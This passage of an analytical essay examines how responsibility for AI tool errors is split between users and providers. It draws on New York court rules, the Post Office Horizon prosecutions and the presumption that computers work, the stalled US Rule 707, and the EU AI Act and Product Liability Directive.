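### The case for making users check

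The user usually knows most about how much harm an error would do. The provider of the lease tool can't tell whether a break date belongs to a parking space or a warehouse, or whether a surveyor will check the date before advising the client. A company that runs a general chatbot knows even less, since the same list of cases could go into a student's notes or a court filing. The user is also the last person to see the output before it can cause any harm, and can refuse to rely on it.

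Some checks are much easier for the user than for the provider. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or so, while the provider would have to stop its model from ever inventing one. If providers paid for every mistake, users would also have less reason to check.

Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds that checking an output would be expensive. She can turn down the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for the parts she can check, verify everything regardless of expense, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk. He warns that some of these options may still expose her to liability. Refusing to use the tool can also be difficult, because in some cases a professional may be negligent for not using AI, and a person who can't afford a lawyer may have no other help.

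### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that an operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water because they didn't know that a valve had stuck open. A light on their panel showed only whether the system had told the valve to open or close. Much of the early blame still fell on the operators.

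Ben Green applies a similar argument to government. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Green objects that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, which fits the experiments on automation bias. He also objects that the requirement makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require the agency to show that the tool suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it proposes.

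Neither argument excuses the lawyers in *Mata*, who could have looked up the cases and didn't. Both apply to the Therac-25's operator in Tyler, whose only dose reading was false. The lease firm's clerk is somewhere between the two. If the firm knows from planted errors that the clerk misses one wrong date in five, it can't fairly treat each miss as a personal failure.

### The evidence that New York's rules assume

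Williams examined whether lawyers can get the information their duties assume they have. He read ten documents, or sets of documents, that bind or guide people in New York's courts. They include the lawyers' conduct rules, the AI policy for court staff, bar association reports and training materials, and the American Bar Association's Opinion 512. Their combined instructions to lawyers are to understand a tool's limits, to check its output as much as the tool and task warrant, and to review a document before signing it. To follow the first two instructions, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at that task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them.

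One training course teaches lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate and whether that rate is acceptable, and experts from the National Center for State Courts recommend independent testing. But the New York State Bar Association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. The court system approves tools for its own staff, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. At a public hearing, the general counsel of a legal aid organisation listed seven questions about AI that the profession needed to answer, and used data from medicine because he had no comparable legal studies.

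Williams argues that New York's institutions have substituted procedure for the missing evidence. They prescribe written policies, training, private trials, advice from specialists and human review. Written policies are easy to audit, but an instruction to "verify the output" doesn't specify how much checking a given tool needs. Specialists also lack settled evidence. When a firm tries a tool on a few documents, nobody outside the firm sees the results, which soon go out of date. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case from June 2026, a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification. The court ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI.

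Gathering evidence then falls to people who are poorly equipped for it. A guide for legal aid organisations tells them to define their own measures of success, including error rates. Judges have had to improvise too. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court typed the same question about an investment's value into Microsoft's Copilot on three court computers and got three different answers.

People without lawyers are in the weakest position. Low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems, so a chatbot may be their only help. If a judge adopts New York's model rule, people without lawyers certify the same review as lawyers do. Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

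However, most lawyers whom courts have sanctioned over AI use cited cases that don't exist, and checking whether a case exists doesn't require knowing the tool's error rate. Williams himself calls citation checking a defined task with adequate tools, and names one of Westlaw's. People without a subscription can search free databases, which hold a large share of published American decisions. For someone with no legal training, judging whether a case supports an argument is harder than finding the case.

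A checking procedure can also work when the error rate is unknown. A lawyer who reads every cited case can find the misdescribed ones whether the tool is wrong one time in five or one time in 500. She needs the error rate only when she wants to check less, as Opinion 512 sometimes allows, or when she worries about omissions, which reading the cited cases won't reveal. *Withers* therefore only weakly supports Williams's argument. The lawyer in that case evidently didn't follow the policy, and a published error rate might not have changed that.

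Williams accepts that good evidence exists for one legal task, sorting documents before a trial by whether they are relevant to the dispute. Courts have accepted software for this for over a decade. The set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the standard the software has to meet is a rate. He argues that statistical methods don't apply to written briefs because each one is unique. That goes too far, because the share of citations that are false is still a rate, and Liu and colleagues measured it for eight models. Reading dates from leases is closer to sorting documents than to writing a brief, so a firm can test how well a tool does it. Williams is right that a firm can't tell from such a rate whether the next brief contains an error.

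### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, hundreds of people got criminal records because courts trusted a computer system and left the accused to prove it wrong. The Post Office began introducing the accounting system Horizon in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

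Earlier law in England and Wales put the burden on the prosecution. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, reproduced in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a computer-produced document was admissible as evidence of a fact only if there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. The computer also had to have been working properly, unless the fault could not have affected the document.

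In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on replacing this rule. The Post Office's lawyers supported the change, calling the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and since 2000 criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. If a defendant can show that the computer may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working correctly.

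Subpostmasters could rarely show this, because the organisation prosecuting them held the evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office knew Horizon had bugs an operator wouldn't see, and did not disclose them to the people it put on trial. The article also cites Paul Marshall, a critic of the repeal, who argued that the Law Commission had wrongly assumed most computer errors were either obvious to the operator or the operator's own fault.

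PLC Magazine's *Technology In Disputes* (2025) reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, while Solicitors Journal reports more than 700. The higher figure averages more than 50 a year. Computer Weekly reports an average of six a year for subpostmasters and their staff in the seven years before Horizon. A rise that large was a reason to test the system, even though a new system might have uncovered thefts that the old accounts had hidden.

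A computer can be right almost all the time and still be poor evidence against a particular person. Suppose that in a network of 10,000 branches, six people each steal a large sum every year, and the software falsely reports a large shortfall at one branch in 1,000. It is right about 99.9 per cent of the branches, but ten of the 16 shortfalls it reports are false. A court that presumes the software is correct will convict ten innocent people along with the six thieves, unless the innocent people can find the bug.

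In 2019 subpostmasters proved in the High Court that computer errors had caused shortfalls that the Post Office had blamed on them. Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in May 2024. By 30 September 2026 more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

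### Whether a different rule would have helped

In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the government attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, not primarily to the presumption. It points out that no rule about computers can stop a party from misleading a court. It also accepts that changing the presumption could help defendants challenge computer evidence and put more onus on whoever supplies it.

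Cases from before Horizon give some support to the government's view. Narinder Aujla ran a branch in Dudley that used Capture, an earlier accounting program. After he couldn't explain losses of £10,000, a court convicted him of theft in March 1998 and jailed him for four months. In November 2026 his became the third Capture conviction to go to the Court of Appeal, as the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* reports. The commission relied partly on a report by independent investigators, who had found a reasonable likelihood that Capture could create false shortfalls. Section 69 was still in force at Aujla's trial, but it did not protect him. The test it set was not always demanding. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, had accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working properly. Requiring the prosecution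 to vouch for a computer is of little use if its witness need not have tested the computer.

The Post Office is contesting the appeals over these older systems, although its chairman told MPs that legislation should overturn the convictions, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output, and leaving out material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It classed breathalyser readouts as recorded material. The Alcotest cases are a good reason to doubt that choice, because a breath tester calculates its result and depends on someone calibrating it properly. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded, argued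 that the burden of proving a system reliable should move to its developers and the prosecution.

Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. The first attempt, in February 2026, would have brought back section 69, as Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from a law reform charity, supported such requirements and mentioned AI and deepfakes as further reasons for them. A milder second attempt, in March, would have removed the presumption but let in computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Its sponsor, Baroness Chakrabarti, withdrew it after the minister promised to deal with the problem through court procedure rules.

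Many prosecutions now include computer evidence, so proving that every computer works would be expensive. The second amendment largely avoided this expense by requiring proof only where someone had a reasonable objection. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt" (Hansard). In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could prove it without access to the system (Hansard). Changing who has to prove what would not give defendants that access.

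In May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedure rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that it worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. The draft mainly concerns hearsay, which here means people's statements stored on a computer. The committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, left the hearsay rules unchanged, and the presumption remains in place.

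### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American judges have been considering a similar problem since before AI evidence became common. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert witness must base an opinion on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A party might avoid these tests by offering a machine's conclusion without an expert, and LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) describes the proposed Rule 707 as closing that loophole. For example, a patient suing a doctor might offer an AI report concluding that the doctor had missed a diagnosis. Under the draft rule, which Law360 quotes, the court could admit the report only if it passed the same tests as an expert's opinion. The output of "basic scientific instruments" would be exempt.

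An advisory committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft rule, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment until February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover complex computer analysis. Other critics feared that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that parties can already do this and suggested that the rule refer to "computer-generated conclusions".

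In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the draft. It planned a small conference for the autumn to gather more views, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Even if Rule 707 passes, it will put the duty on the party that offers the output in court and none on the tool's provider. But a party that has to show a tool is reliable will probably want test results from the provider, and may choose a different tool if it can't get them.

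### Providers and deployers in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between providers and deployers, its word for organisations that use an AI system in their work. The heaviest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess a person's credit:

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Test the system and manage its risks | Follow the provider's instructions |
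| State its accuracy in the instructions, with the measures used | Make sure that any input data it controls suits the purpose |
| Design it so that people can oversee it | Assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it |
| Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Monitor it after sale and report serious incidents | Monitor it in use and tell the provider about risks |

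This split meets some of Green's objections. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition cameras, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require evidence that human oversight catches a particular share of errors.

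Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until as late as 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A firm should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to its system.

Much office work falls outside the high-risk rules. A tool that helps a judge research the law is generally high-risk, but the same tool used in a law firm generally isn't. A program that reads dates from leases isn't either, so these rules don't require its provider to tell customers its error rate.

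The new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after a product has caused harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces later through an update.

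The directive nearly reverses the presumption on which the subpostmasters lost their cases. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presumes the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it.

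However, the directive covers only individuals, and only certain kinds of harm: death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program could claim under it. A company that misses a break date and owes another five years' rent could not, because it isn't an individual and its loss is purely financial. A subpostmaster who had repaid money that was never missing would also have struggled to fit that loss into these categories. Britain has left the EU, so the directive doesn't bind it.

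### Ways to share the duty

A provider can often reduce errors more cheaply than its customers can. In the lease example, the firm spends £5,000 a month on checking and uncaught errors when the tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If the provider halved the error rate, that cost would fall to £4,000. If the improvement cost £200,000, one firm would need almost 17 years to recover the money, so it would never pay for the work alone. If 500 such firms use the tool, they would together save £500,000 a month, enough to cover the improvement in less than two weeks.

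The provider will make this improvement only if it gains from it. Publishing error rates would help, because customers could then pay more for the better tool. It is also the cheapest measure, since the provider tests once and every customer can read the result. But the provider chooses the test, and Epic's first figures for its sepsis model did not hold up in other hospitals. The provider would also have to say exactly what it tested, and test again whenever the tool changes.

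Independent testers have less reason than providers do to choose a flattering test. But they need money and access, and a provider can refuse to take part. At least one withdrew when Vals AI let companies do so before publication. Williams proposes that computer scientists build shared test sets and software that lets organisations run standard tests on their own private documents.

Sharing results could greatly help legal aid organisations, which must now measure error rates alone. If one organisation tests a tool on 10 documents and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. If 40 organisations each get this result and pool their data, the limit for the whole group falls to 0.75 per cent. They would have to use the same version of the tool, the same kind of document and the same definition of an error. The tool could still do badly on one organisation's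 documents, so each would also need a small test of its own.

Making providers liable gives them a reason to fix faults that customers would never find. But liability applies only after harm has occurred, and someone has to trace that harm to the tool. Liability for every wrong answer would also be hard to justify for a general chatbot, whose provider can't know what people will do with its answers. The provider might raise its prices or refuse legal and medical questions, which would hurt people who have no other help.

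It would be fairer to hold each side responsible for the problems it can see. Users should be responsible for an invented case or a date that doesn't match the lease, because they could have compared the output with its source. The provider should be responsible for false claims about accuracy, changes it makes without telling customers, and faults in its servers. Courts don't yet divide the blame this way. The lawyer who relied on a company's assurance of accurate citations still had to pay the $3,500 fine.

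Responsibility for omissions is the hardest to assign, because the user can't find them without redoing the work and the provider can't see the user's documents. The provider can at least measure how often the tool misses something in test documents, and the user can then decide whether that rate is low enough for the task.

A firm that buys a tool can write much of this division into the contract. The contract could require the provider to state the error rate for each kind of document, give notice before changing the model, keep the previous version available for a few weeks and report any fault that may have affected past outputs. It could also make the provider pay for rechecking those outputs. A large provider may refuse such terms to a small firm, but would find it harder to refuse a professional body such as RICS, which could negotiate a standard contract for all its members.
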